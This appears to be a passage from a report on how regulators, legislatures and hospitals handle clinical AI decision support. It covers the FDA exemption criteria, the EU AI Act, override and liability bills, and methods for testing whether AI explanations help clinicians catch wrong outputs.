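Software that analyses X-rays fails the first criterion, so adding a heat map cannot exempt it. Software that analyses "patterns", which the FDA takes to mean repeated measurements, also fails this criterion. A stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is a pattern, for example, but a single blood glucose result is medical information.

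The FDA's examples of devices include software that detects sepsis from a patient's data and alerts a clinician, and software that uses hourly oxygen and heart-rate readings to warn that a patient is deteriorating. Both closely resemble the ward alerts that nurses and doctors have to judge at night.

A developer has to meet the fourth criterion only to keep software exempt from device regulation. If a sepsis alert is already a device, the criterion does not require anyone to explain it, although the FDA can require other evidence that the product is safe and effective. This approach is defensible because a regulator can check software that clinicians have no time to check. But the regulator judges the product as a whole and cannot catch a wrong output for one patient.

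### What a clinician must be able to review

The FDA recommends that developers disclose four kinds of information to meet the fourth criterion. The table lists each kind with the grounds for an override it could support.

| Recommended disclosure | Ground for an override |
|---|---|
| Purpose, intended users and intended patients | The patient is unlike those the software is meant for |
| Required inputs, how to obtain them and how good the data must be | The clinician knows something the software does not use, or an input is wrong |
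| How the developers built and tested the algorithm, on which data and with what results | The patient belongs to a group with little data or poor results |
| Relevant facts about this patient, including missing, corrupted or unexpected values | An input is wrong or absent |

These disclosures cover much of what clinicians request in interviews, but none of the four would directly reveal that a model had relied on a bad cue. The FDA comes closest when it adds that clinicians would benefit from understanding "how the logic was applied for the patient", such as how the patient's data matched a guideline's criteria.

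The FDA gives three examples of software that meets the criterion. One suggests follow-up for people with chronic lung disease based on their age and daily step count. The screen shows both inputs and the measurement dates, compares the patient with similar people in a database, and warns if many days of data are missing. A doctor could easily check all of this. The other two examples match patients to treatment guidelines and to published studies. None of the three uses a feature attribution or a heat map, so they offer little guidance to developers of more complicated models.

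In practice, the fourth criterion requires information that clinicians can review, but not proof that an explanation is faithful to the model. The FDA's discussion of the criterion includes no test of an explanation against the model. It suggests only that some developers may need usability testing, and clinicians can understand a false explanation as easily as a true one. The statutory test is what the software is intended to do, and a developer can sincerely intend to enable review without achieving it. A lawyer could still argue that the criterion already requires faithfulness, because a reason that played no part in a recommendation is not its "basis". The FDA also wants recommendations to rest on inputs that "do not omit material information".

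The FDA does not consider software for a critical, time-sensitive decision to meet the fourth criterion for the exemption, whatever the developer discloses, because the clinician probably won't have time to review the basis for its recommendation. The agency also considers how automated the software is. According to the guidance, automation bias can lead clinicians to follow incorrect advice or fail to act because the software gave no prompt. The FDA expects this bias to be stronger when decisions are urgent.

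Two of its examples show the effect of this rule. The agency does not intend to enforce device requirements against software that predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. It does intend to regulate the same software if the prediction covers the next 24 hours. The software could show the same explanation in both cases. Time is relevant, but it is an imperfect guide to whether a clinician can review a prediction. A nurse can recount a patient's breaths in a minute, but a doctor may be unable to tell whether a feature list is faithful even with several hours to review it.

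### Changes since 2022

The main change from the FDA's previous guidance, issued in 2022, is a more relaxed reading of the third criterion that allows software to give a single recommendation, according to Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*. The FDA still regards a specific diagnosis or directive as failing that criterion, but it does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. For example, software can then recommend a particular antibiotic, based on symptoms and earlier treatment, without FDA clearance.

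Lists of options still count as support for a clinician's judgement, even when the software ranks them. But ranked lists did little to protect radiologists' judgement in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, so the new policy may reduce scrutiny less than it first appears to.

The FDA also gave time and automation a larger role in the fourth criterion. According to an article in the National Law Review, the updated guidance still treats urgency as a problem under the third criterion in at least one place, possibly by oversight, and many health care settings could count as time-critical. A developer who wants to avoid regulation therefore has a reason to describe a product as suitable for unhurried decisions, even if hospitals later use it for urgent ones.

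### Disclosure inside health-record software

In its HTI-1 regulation, the federal health IT office finalised a separate rule for companies that make electronic health records. According to the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US doctors' organisation, the rule requires these companies to make certain information about the AI in their products available to physicians and other users. For predictive tools, this includes the intended use, training data, inputs and validation results. The information describes the tool in general and does not explain individual predictions.

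This kind of disclosure is better than a feature list in that someone can check the facts before any patient is involved. It would also help a clinician decide whether a patient resembles those in the training data. But in December 2025 the same office proposed removing the requirement as part of a wider plan to cut certification rules, so hospitals should not build their own oversight around it.

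The AMA reports that another federal rule, which prohibits discrimination in health programmes, requires physicians to make "reasonable efforts" to identify and reduce discriminatory harm from algorithms. The AMA opposed this requirement when the government proposed it. Its concern looks reasonable, since heat maps did not reliably expose the biased models in the *JAMA* experiment. A doctor can hardly identify such a bias from what the screen shows for one patient, and would need results for different groups of patients.

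### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) sets requirements directly for "high-risk" systems, rather than making explanation a condition of exemption. AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if the device rules require an outside body to assess it. This includes most software that informs diagnosis or treatment.

Article 13 requires developers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for its users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's accuracy, its known risks and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups. They must also describe any technical features that help explain the output, but only "where applicable", so a developer could comply without explaining each prediction. Like the FDA's criterion, the article sets a purpose but does not specify how to show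 that an explanation achieves it.

Under Article 14, the system must allow the people overseeing it to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to decide not to use it in a particular situation, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to ensure that these people have the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

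The duty to give overseers authority would matter in a case like that of Melissa Beebe, the California nurse who followed a sepsis alert she believed was wrong. Under a rule like Article 26, her hospital would have had to decide whether nurses were overseeing the model. If they were, requiring a doctor's approval for every override would be hard to justify. But the hospital could assign oversight to doctors instead, and nurses would still need their approval to override an alert.

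Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives a person affected by certain decisions the right to a "clear and meaningful" explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The patient holds this right, which applies after the decision and covers the decision rather than the model's computation. A hospital might satisfy it by telling a patient that a triage model rated them low priority and that a nurse agreed after examining them. That explanation could help the patient challenge the decision, but it would not have helped the nurse decide whether to trust the score.

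The right is also limited to systems listed in the Act's Annex III. The list includes software for emergency patient triage, but medical devices as such fall under a different annex. If diagnostic software misreads a patient's scan, the patient would therefore usually have no claim under Article 86, although data protection law may offer one.

Hospitals will have to wait for most of these protections. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for systems in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, including medical devices, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Until then, developers of medical software still have to follow the EU's existing device rules.

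### A federal right to override

The *Right to Override Act* (2025), S. 2997, is the most detailed US proposal on clinicians' disagreement with a model. Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal introduced it on 9 October 2025, and the Senate referred it to its health committee. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

The bill would require employers to let health professionals override an output "in a timely manner" when they judge this appropriate for the patient and are acting within their scope of practice. Employers would have to train staff in how and when to override, and explain the system's limits and possible biases. They would also need a committee, with at least as many non-managers as managers, that met every quarter to review how the policies were working. An employer could not dismiss, demote or discipline someone for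 an override that followed these rules, or give them a worse schedule. Fines for retaliation could reach $76,987 per violation, and $769,870 for repeat violations.

This would address several of the obstacles that nurses describe, and the committee would receive recorded overrides. But the protection depends on scope of practice. If state law or a hospital's valid protocol left a decision to doctors, a nurse in Beebe's position might still need approval. The bill also defines an override as "making a decision contrary to" the output. It is unclear whether this covers partial agreement, as when a doctor gives fluids first and the recommended drug two hours later.

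The bill also restricts "override data", meaning any record of whether staff followed the software. Employers could not share such data about an identifiable professional, but could still review how the system performed. This would make it harder to rank nurses by how often they follow the software, which is a good reason for the rule. It could also make errors harder to trace on a small ward, where the only two overrides might plainly come from one person and so could not be shared. The restriction does not apply in malpractice cases, so a lawyer for an injured patient could still obtain the log.

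### California's vetoed bill

California came closer to enacting such protections. Assembly Member Liz Ortega's bill, AB 2575, originally required health facilities to tell staff they could override decision support. The California Assembly's *AB 2575* (2026), an analysis of the April version, describes a written notice telling workers who provide direct care that they could override decision support when they judged it appropriate for the patient or necessary to meet the standard of care or comply with the law.

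Amendments weakened this part of the bill. The June version, the California Legislature's *Health care services* (2026), replaced automatic disclosure with disclosure on request and dropped the override notice. Staff could ask for an inventory of the systems in use and a summary of how each one generated its outputs, but the amended list of what they could request no longer included the system's inputs. That was a loss, because a clinician who knows the inputs can tell at once whether the software could have used a particular fact. The bill called for "qualitative" measures of performance, so it did not clearly entitle a nurse to know how many alerts were false.

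The June version kept stronger protections against retaliation. An employer could not punish a worker "based solely on" overriding an output or relying on one. Covering both was sensible, since a hospital can blame a nurse for following bad advice as well as for rejecting good advice. But "solely" would have let an employer defend itself by citing a second reason, such as slow work on the same shift.

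The bill's liability clause barred anyone who had developed, modified, selected or deployed a system from arguing that a clinician's failure to override it was a superseding cause, which is a later event that breaks the link between a defendant's fault and the harm. If a faulty model recommended discharge, a doctor agreed and the patient died, the developer could not escape liability altogether by saying that the doctor should have stepped in. It could still ask the jury to assign the doctor part of the blame.

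National Nurses United (2026) treated retaliation and blame as parts of the same problem, arguing that the bill would let nurses override outputs without fear and stop companies from scapegoating the health worker who had used the tool. The argument is strong where a hospital presents its staff as a safeguard but does not give them the power to act as one. It is weaker where a clinician had the time, the authority and a clear reason to reject the output, but accepted it anyway.

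Hospitals and doctors had their own reasons to object. The liability clause covered whoever had "selected" or "deployed" a system, so a hospital could not have defended its choice of product by pointing to a nurse's inaction. Hospitals generally want developers to be responsible for monitoring performance, because buyers have difficulty finding flaws in an opaque system. The disclosure duties also applied to physicians' offices, and a doctor who broke them would have answered to the state medical board. A small practice might have had to keep records about software it had not built and did not understand.

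Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 30 September 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), Newsom objected that the state's Labor Commissioner would have to decide questions about clinical standards that were beyond the office's expertise. The objection has some merit, because a hospital accused of retaliation would probably reply that it had disciplined the nurse for poor care, and the commissioner would then need to judge that care. The legislature could fix this problem and keep the protection by requiring advice from a professional board. Newsom did not discuss the liability clause, so his reasons for rejecting it are unknown.

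The same day, Newsom signed most of the other AI bills that unions wanted. Johnson (2026), in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*, reports that seven of the unions' nine bills became law and both vetoed bills would have protected health care workers. Lorena Gonzalez, president of the California Labor Federation, welcomed the signings but wanted more regulation of AI in health care.

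Another bill from the same session, AB 1979, did become law. According to Nonalgorithmic, it requires health facilities to take "reasonable steps" to preserve a licensed clinician's independent judgement when decision support informs care. The law also bars AI from independently performing tasks reserved for licensed professionals. It includes the principle behind AB 2575 but not the specific protections for people who act on it. A nurse who is punished for overriding an alert could argue that the hospital had failed to take reasonable steps, but would have to show that this general duty covered the case.

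### Who is liable for a wrong decision

Lawsuits over a model's advice are most likely when a clinician follows a wrong output or overrides a correct one. Correct overrides rarely reach a court because the patient comes to no harm, even though they outnumbered harmful ones by about seven to one at the hospitals using TREWS.

Mock trials suggest that juries are hard on doctors who wrongly disagree with AI. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes simulated cases in which a radiologist missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. Jurors sided with the patient more often when AI had flagged the problem (72.9% of the time for the bleed and 78.7% for the cancer) than when it had agreed with the radiologist. Fewer jurors ruled against the radiologist when they learned the AI's error rate.

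An alert's error rate affects how careless an override looks. If four out of five alerts are false, as at Stanford's threshold for the deterioration index, dismissing one after a proper examination is often reasonable. A juror who sees only the missed diagnosis and the correct alert cannot know this, so publishing error rates would help clinicians in court as well as at the bedside. A plausible explanation displayed beside the alert makes it easier to excuse a doctor who followed bad advice, but harder to excuse one who rejected good advice.

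Both mock cases involved a radiologist who was wrong and an AI that was right, so they don't show how juries would treat a doctor who followed a wrong output. Michael Bernstein of Brown University, who led the research, worries that doctors will practise "defensive medicine", ordering unnecessary scans to protect themselves. They would then follow the AI more often without getting better at judging when to follow it.

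When a clinician follows a wrong output, the software company may argue that the clinician could have overridden it. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) cites a wrongful death case in Alabama over a screening tool for heart abnormalities. The developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. The fourth FDA criterion could support a similar defence, since exempt software is meant for clinicians who do not rely primarily on it. A right to override can therefore leave the clinician with more of the blame, particularly if the explanation was too poor to reveal the error. However, Martin Hilbert of the University of California, Davis, sees courts moving towards holding companies responsible for what their systems do.

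An AMA brief from autumn 2026 gives physicians, developers and health care organisations distinct duties, according to Vaidya (2026) in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*. Bruce (2026) reports in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* that the brief also targets indemnification clauses, which can make a buyer cover the seller's legal losses. Such a clause could leave a hospital paying for a fault in a model it could not inspect.

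In November the AMA went further and called for laws to protect physicians who used an AI product as intended when it harms a patient. It wants hospitals, insurers and vendors to be held responsible for harm from tools they require physicians to use, and AI companies to carry insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. In one of its examples, an AI product makes a plausible treatment recommendation based on incomplete laboratory results, and the physician may be unable to verify the inputs.

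The AMA's case is convincing for tools that doctors must use and cannot check. A broader liability shield would be risky if it protected only doctors who followed the software, because agreeing with the software would then be the safest legal choice. A fairer rule would protect any reasonable decision to follow or override the software, judged by what the clinician could have known at the time. Bernstein's team found that double-checking AI results could reduce both the risk of a malpractice claim and jurors' belief that a doctor had been careless. Hospitals largely determine whether doctors have time to double-check, which is a good reason for them to share the liability.

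## How to judge explanations in a deployed system

The main US and European rules don't specify a test of faithfulness, so a hospital has to choose its own tests of whether its explanations work. Some published schemes measure whether explanations are faithful, while others measure what readers think of them, what clinicians decide after seeing them, or what happens to patients. Few studies measure more than one of these. *Explainable AI in Clinical Decision Support Systems* reviewed 62 studies, of which 16 measured faithfulness and nine asked clinicians to rate explanations. *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task* (2022) counted 102 works on medical imaging, of which only 5% combined computational tests with an evaluation by physicians.

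### Published evaluation schemes

*Guidelines and Evaluation of Clinical Explainable AI in Medical Image Analysis* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2022) presents the Clinical Explainable AI (XAI) Guidelines. They require an explanation to be understandable, relevant to the clinical decision, faithful to the model and quick to produce. It must also have "informative plausibility", meaning that it looks reasonable when the model is right and unreasonable when the model is wrong. Under the guidelines, faithfulness is a precondition for informative plausibility.

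Jin and colleagues applied these criteria to 16 heat-map methods, on scans of brain tumours and knees. In deletion tests, the best methods clearly beat random maps on the brain scans, but none did on the knee scans. They scored plausibility by comparing the maps with outlines of the abnormality. For one method, Occlusion, the median score was 0.55 when the model graded a tumour correctly and 0.24 when it did not. But the two groups overlapped heavily, and maps of high-grade tumours scored higher whether or not the model was right. On the knee scans, no method gave more plausible maps for correct predictions. The researchers concluded that none of the 16 methods was fit for clinical use. They did not test whether the maps changed anyone's decisions.

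Staff at the US Food and Drug Administration propose a different order in *Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2025). They test consistency first, then plausibility, then faithfulness, and ask clinicians to test usefulness only if the explanation passes all three. This saves clinicians' time, but testing plausibility before faithfulness could discard the explanations a hospital most needs to see, such as a faithful heat map that shows the model relies on printed text. Lago and colleagues recognise that such a map can be faithful, and they recommend measuring plausibility and faithfulness independently. They set no pass marks, and their worked example on 150 synthetic mammograms did not reach the usefulness test.

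*Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* (Brankovic, Cook and colleagues, 2025) presents a 14-item checklist that puts more emphasis on actionability. Clinicians rate each explanation's relevance, coherence and actionability on four-point scales. Developers also compare the main factors behind correct and incorrect predictions, which could reveal a recurring fault. However, the "correctness" item compares explanations with a reference answer, not with the model's behaviour, and no item covers overrides or patient outcomes.

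The checklist also advises showing clinicians only highly relevant, actionable variables, with others, such as length of stay, as optional context. If the model relied heavily on length of stay, leaving it out would make the explanation less faithful and could hide a reason to override the prediction. *Exploring the potential of XAI methods in generating clinically meaningful explanations*, a study of glucose prediction, reports meeting the checklist's plausibility requirement through a clinician review and a literature search, but neither shows that the explanations were faithful. *A generative AI multi-agent framework with integrated XAI governance for cancer diagnostics* notes that the checklist still needs prospective validation and that no validated instrument covers both faithfulness and clinical relevance.

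DECIDE-AI is a guideline for reporting small, early studies in live care. Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues developed its 27 items with 151 experts and published them in *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* (2022). The group left out interpretability because there was no accepted way to measure it, and some experts doubted that it affected a tool's clinical value. Researchers can therefore follow the guideline fully without reporting whether an explanation works. In its favour, the guideline treats clinicians as study participants and gives clinicians' reasons for departing from the output as an example of data to collect. *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy* likewise asks researchers to document how clinicians review, override or act on recommendations.

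*Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (Alattal, Khoshravan Azar and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot study by a working group that the UK medicines regulator convened. Eight clinicians judged the heart attack risk of ten synthetic patients, two of whom the model had misclassified. They then saw the model's prediction, its confidence and an explanation. In five of the six cases where they had disagreed with the model, they moved towards its answer. Accuracy improved overall, but in one case they adopted the model's wrong answer for a high-risk patient. Everyone saw the prediction and explanation together, so the study cannot separate their effects. The neural network being explained had the lowest AUC of the three candidate models, 0.80 against 0.96 for the best, so a hospital would do better to replace it before working on explanations.

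| Scheme | Faithfulness | Readers' opinions | Decisions | Patient outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | Tested | Collected | Not tested | Not tested |
| Lago and colleagues | Tested | Proposed | Proposed | Not included |
| Brankovic and colleagues | No direct test | Rating scales | Not included | Not included |
| Vasey and colleagues | Not included | Reported if collected | Reported if collected | Reported if collected |
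| Alattal and colleagues | Not tested | Collected | Tested on synthetic patients | Not tested |

Written reasons should also be scored so that many minor points cannot outweigh a dangerous omission. Jiang and colleagues cite a study in which language models met 80% to 90% of simple, low-stakes criteria but only 32% to 42% of those essential for safety. They recommend capping the total score when an answer fails a safety-critical item. Such a score measures the quality of the text, so a hospital would have to test faithfulness separately.

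### A sequence of tests for a hospital

A hospital could combine parts of these schemes with the methods of the clinician experiments. The table separates published practice from inference.

| Step | Published practice | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Test faithfulness | Comparing explanations with random ones | Repeating this on the hospital's own patients, with a pass mark set in advance |
| 2. Test whether clinicians can spot wrong outputs | Experiments on written cases with known errors | Requiring a good result before launch |
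| 3. Record overrides in live use | Comparing clinicians' responses with later diagnoses, as at the TREWS hospitals | Linking each correct or harmful override to the explanation shown |
| 4. Randomise whether clinicians see the explanation | Randomising explanations in vignettes and whole tools in trials | Randomising only the explanation during live care |
| 5. Track time and patient groups | Timing decisions and checking models for bias | Weighing these costs against any gain in overrides |
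| 6. Repeat after each update | Recording versions and changes in performance | Repeating the explanation tests as well |

The faithfulness test needs two baselines. The first is a random list of features, as in the deletion tests. For the second, the hospital should rerun the explanation on unchanged records, because some methods give a different list each time. Alattal and colleagues ran LIME 20 times per patient for this reason. The hospital should also report results separately for important groups, such as patients with missing tests.

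Next, clinicians should judge past cases whose correct answers are known, with half the clinicians seeing only the prediction and half also seeing the explanation. Suppose that clinicians without explanations doubt 40% of the wrong outputs and 20% of the right ones. If the figures with explanations are 55% and 35%, the explanations have made clinicians more suspicious but no better at telling wrong outputs from right ones. If the figures are 55% and 20%, the explanations have helped clinicians catch more errors without making them doubt more of the right outputs.

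Some errors will pass this test however good the explanation is. In one of Alattal and colleagues' examples, the model wrongly predicted, with 97% confidence, that a patient was at high risk. The reasons included age over 75, an irregular heartbeat, kidney disease and a past stroke. These are all medically valid risk factors, so a clinician had no obvious reason to reject the prediction.

Once the model is live, the hospital should log each output, the explanation shown and what the clinician did. Reviewers should update the entry if the clinician later changes course. They should also sample patients the model did not flag. Otherwise they will miss cases where a clinician rightly acted despite a low score, or wrongly trusted a low score.

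Randomising the explanation is easier to justify ethically than randomising the alert, because every clinician still receives the prediction. The simplest way is to show the explanation for a random half of cases, but clinicians may apply what they learn from those cases to the others. For example, a doctor who learns from several explanations that a score is too low for asthmatic patients will use that knowledge when no explanation appears. The comparison would then understate the benefit of the explanations.

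Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, found that only 51 of 274 trials of algorithmic assistance dealt with how clinicians adapt to a tool over repeated use. They showed that randomising case by case gives biased results when clinicians come to trust the tool too much, tire of alerts or gradually learn when to rely on it. They propose giving some clinicians the tool throughout, giving others none, and having the rest start or stop at staggered times. In the control group, the software runs silently and records what it would have shown.

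This method is designed for whole tools, but it could also measure the effect of explanations. Suppose clinicians who have never seen explanations correct 40% of wrong outputs, those seeing them for the first time correct 50%, and those who have had them for six months correct 43%. The immediate effect is +10 percentage points, the effect of habituation is −7, and the overall effect is +3. If the hospital removes the explanations after six months and clinicians then correct only 36%, relying on explanations has made them worse at finding errors unaided.

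A hospital that only needs the overall effect can randomise each clinician to one display for the whole study. Wang and Baiocchi find that this can require fewer participants. Both designs assume that clinicians do not influence one another, which is doubtful on a ward where doctors and nurses discuss the same patients. Randomising whole wards may be safer in that case.

The time explanations take is easier to measure than differences between patient groups, because each group includes only some of the cases. To measure the same effect reliably in a group that makes up 10% of patients, a hospital needs ten times as many patients overall.

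Updating the algorithm during a long trial conflicts with Wang and Baiocchi's assumption that it stays fixed. After an update, a hospital can quickly repeat the faithfulness test, and rerun the clinician test if the explanations have changed. It should not automatically pool live results from different versions. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) proposes suspending an AI system's actions when the conditions supporting them fail. A hospital could apply the same rule to explanations and hide them until the new version passes testing.

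### When treatment changes the outcome

Correct overrides are hard to count mainly because treatment can prevent the event the model predicted. If a patient with a sepsis alert receives antibiotics and recovers, the recovery does not show that the alert was wrong.

The table shows an invented example with 100 alerts. Without treatment, 20 of the patients would deteriorate. Doctors treat 50 patients, including 15 of those 20, and treatment prevents deterioration in nine.

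| Doctor's response | Patients | Would deteriorate without treatment | Deteriorated in the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated | 50 | 15 | 6 |
| Dismissed the alert | 50 | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 100 | 20 | 11 |

The alerts' true precision is 20%, but the precision calculated from the records is 11%. An audit based on outcomes would count all 44 treated patients who did well as false alerts that doctors should have overridden, although nine of them did well because of treatment. If treatment improved enough to save all 15 treated patients who needed it, the apparent precision would drop to 5%.

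Diagnostic models have a related problem. A biopsy can show whether a scan was read correctly, but doctors usually order one only if they suspect disease. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) calls this the selective labels problem, because people's decisions determine which outcomes anyone observes.

Blinded expert review is one partial remedy. Two or more clinicians could read the record as it stood at the time of the alert, without seeing the prediction, the explanation, the treating doctor's decision or what happened later. They would judge whether the patient needed action then, so a successful treatment could not make the alert look false. But they would not know what the treating doctor saw and did not write down, so they might mistake a well-founded override for a harmful one.

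The hospital should correct the reviewers' agreement for chance. If two reviewers each call 90% of alerts false, they would agree 82% of the time by chance. Actual agreement of 90% is therefore less than halfway from chance to perfect agreement. In Jin and colleagues' study, neurosurgeons' agreement on the quality of heat maps was close to chance on one measure and below the usual cutoff on another. Judging whether a patient needed treatment may be easier, but the hospital should check this before relying on a single reviewer.

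Running the model silently before launch removes the influence of its alerts, although staff will still treat patients they are worried about. The results therefore show how well the model predicts outcomes under usual care. Delaying an alert until a clinician has recorded a first judgement can show whether the alert changed their mind, but this suits routine scans better than urgent ward alerts. Once good evidence shows that an alert helps patients, withholding it to collect cleaner data is hard to justify.

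If a hospital randomly assigns clinicians to see explanations or not, it does not have to decide what would have happened to each patient. It can attribute a difference in deaths between the two groups' patients to the explanations, within the limits of chance. The outcome must not depend on clinicians' orders, which rules out the standard sepsis definition because it requires antibiotics. Randomisation cannot identify which individual overrides were correct, so the hospital would still need expert review to find out why an explanation helped or failed.

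### How many cases a trial needs

Suppose clinicians correct 40% of wrong outputs without an explanation, and a hospital wants to detect a rise to 50%. With the usual 5% significance level and 80% power (the chance of detecting a real effect of that size), the number of wrong outputs needed in each arm is the same as for a rise from 50% to 60%:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.4 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5] ÷ (0.5 − 0.4)² ≈ 385.

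If the model is wrong 10% of the time, each arm needs about 3,850 cases. The formula assumes that decisions are independent, but some clinicians override much more readily than others. To allow for this, researchers multiply the sample size by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of wrong outputs each clinician sees and ρ is the correlation between decisions by the same clinician. With 20 wrong outputs per clinician and a correlation of 0.05, the multiplier is 1.95.

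| Share of outputs that are wrong | Cases per arm, independent decisions | Cases per arm, allowing for clustering |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | About 480 | About 940 |
| 10% | About 3,850 | About 7,510 |
| 5% | About 7,700 | About 15,020 |
| 1% | About 38,500 | About 75,100 |

The top row resembles Stanford's deterioration alerts, most of which are false. A hospital could fairly quickly study how doctors dismiss such alerts, but it would take far longer to study rare errors, such as reassuring scores for patients who are about to deteriorate.

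A small hospital with 50 predictions a week and a 10% error rate would need about three years to complete both arms if decisions were independent, and almost six years with this amount of clustering. It would also need 38 clinicians in each arm. More cases cannot fully make up for too few clinicians. With ten per arm and the same correlation, even unlimited cases would provide no more information than 200 independent wrong outputs, well short of the 385 needed.

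A trial of this size may also fail to detect harm from an explanation. If 10% of outputs are wrong, a 10-point rise in the share of them that clinicians correctly override corrects ten more errors per 1,000 cases. A rise in harmful overrides from 10% to 11.1% of correct outputs would cancel that gain. A trial with 3,850 cases per arm would have only about a one-in-three chance of detecting such a rise, even without clustering. The hospital should report the uncertainty in the net effect and not treat a non-significant rise in harmful overrides as evidence of safety.

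Small hospitals could pool their results, provided they use the same model version and explanation and randomise within each site. They can also review individual errors without estimating a rate. One harmful override caused by a misleading heat map justifies an investigation. Finding none is weak reassurance, because a hospital that finds no harmful overrides among 60 correct outputs can rule out only rates above about 5%.

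### Planted errors in simulation

Wrong outputs accumulate too slowly in live care, but a simulation can include as many as the test needs. If half of the simulated cases contain an error, each arm needs 770 cases instead of 3,850. With the same allowance for clustering, each arm would need 38 clinicians judging 40 cases each. The hospital could run this test before launch and repeat a shorter version after major updates.

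The best cases would be real errors from the silent period, shown with the explanations the software produced for them. Invented errors are useful for testing a specific danger, such as a model that relies on a chest drain, but they may be easier or harder to spot than real ones. A false prediction written by hand has no faithful explanation, so the team would have to alter the patient's data or the model and generate a new explanation.

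Lago and colleagues cite a study by Bernstein and colleagues in which deliberately wrong computer marks made readers of chest X-rays perform worse. Planted errors can therefore reveal how easily clinicians are misled, but for the same reason nobody should plant them in the care of real patients. A false alert could lead to unnecessary treatment, and false reassurance could delay treatment a patient needs. Even an invented patient on a live ward list could draw a nurse away from someone who is ill.

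Clinicians may become unusually wary in a simulation with this many errors, as they may with the vignettes. A lower error rate is more realistic but requires more cases. At 10%, a clinician would have to judge 200 cases to see 20 errors, which is a lot to ask of ward staff.

Clinicians should agree in advance to a test that may include false outputs, without knowing which ones are false. Afterwards, the hospital should show them every false output that was included on purpose, so that nobody is left with false medical beliefs or an unfounded distrust of the model. It should also keep individual scores out of disciplinary files. Staff who fear punishment for missing an error may override everything that looks doubtful, and the test would then measure their caution instead of the effect of the explanation.
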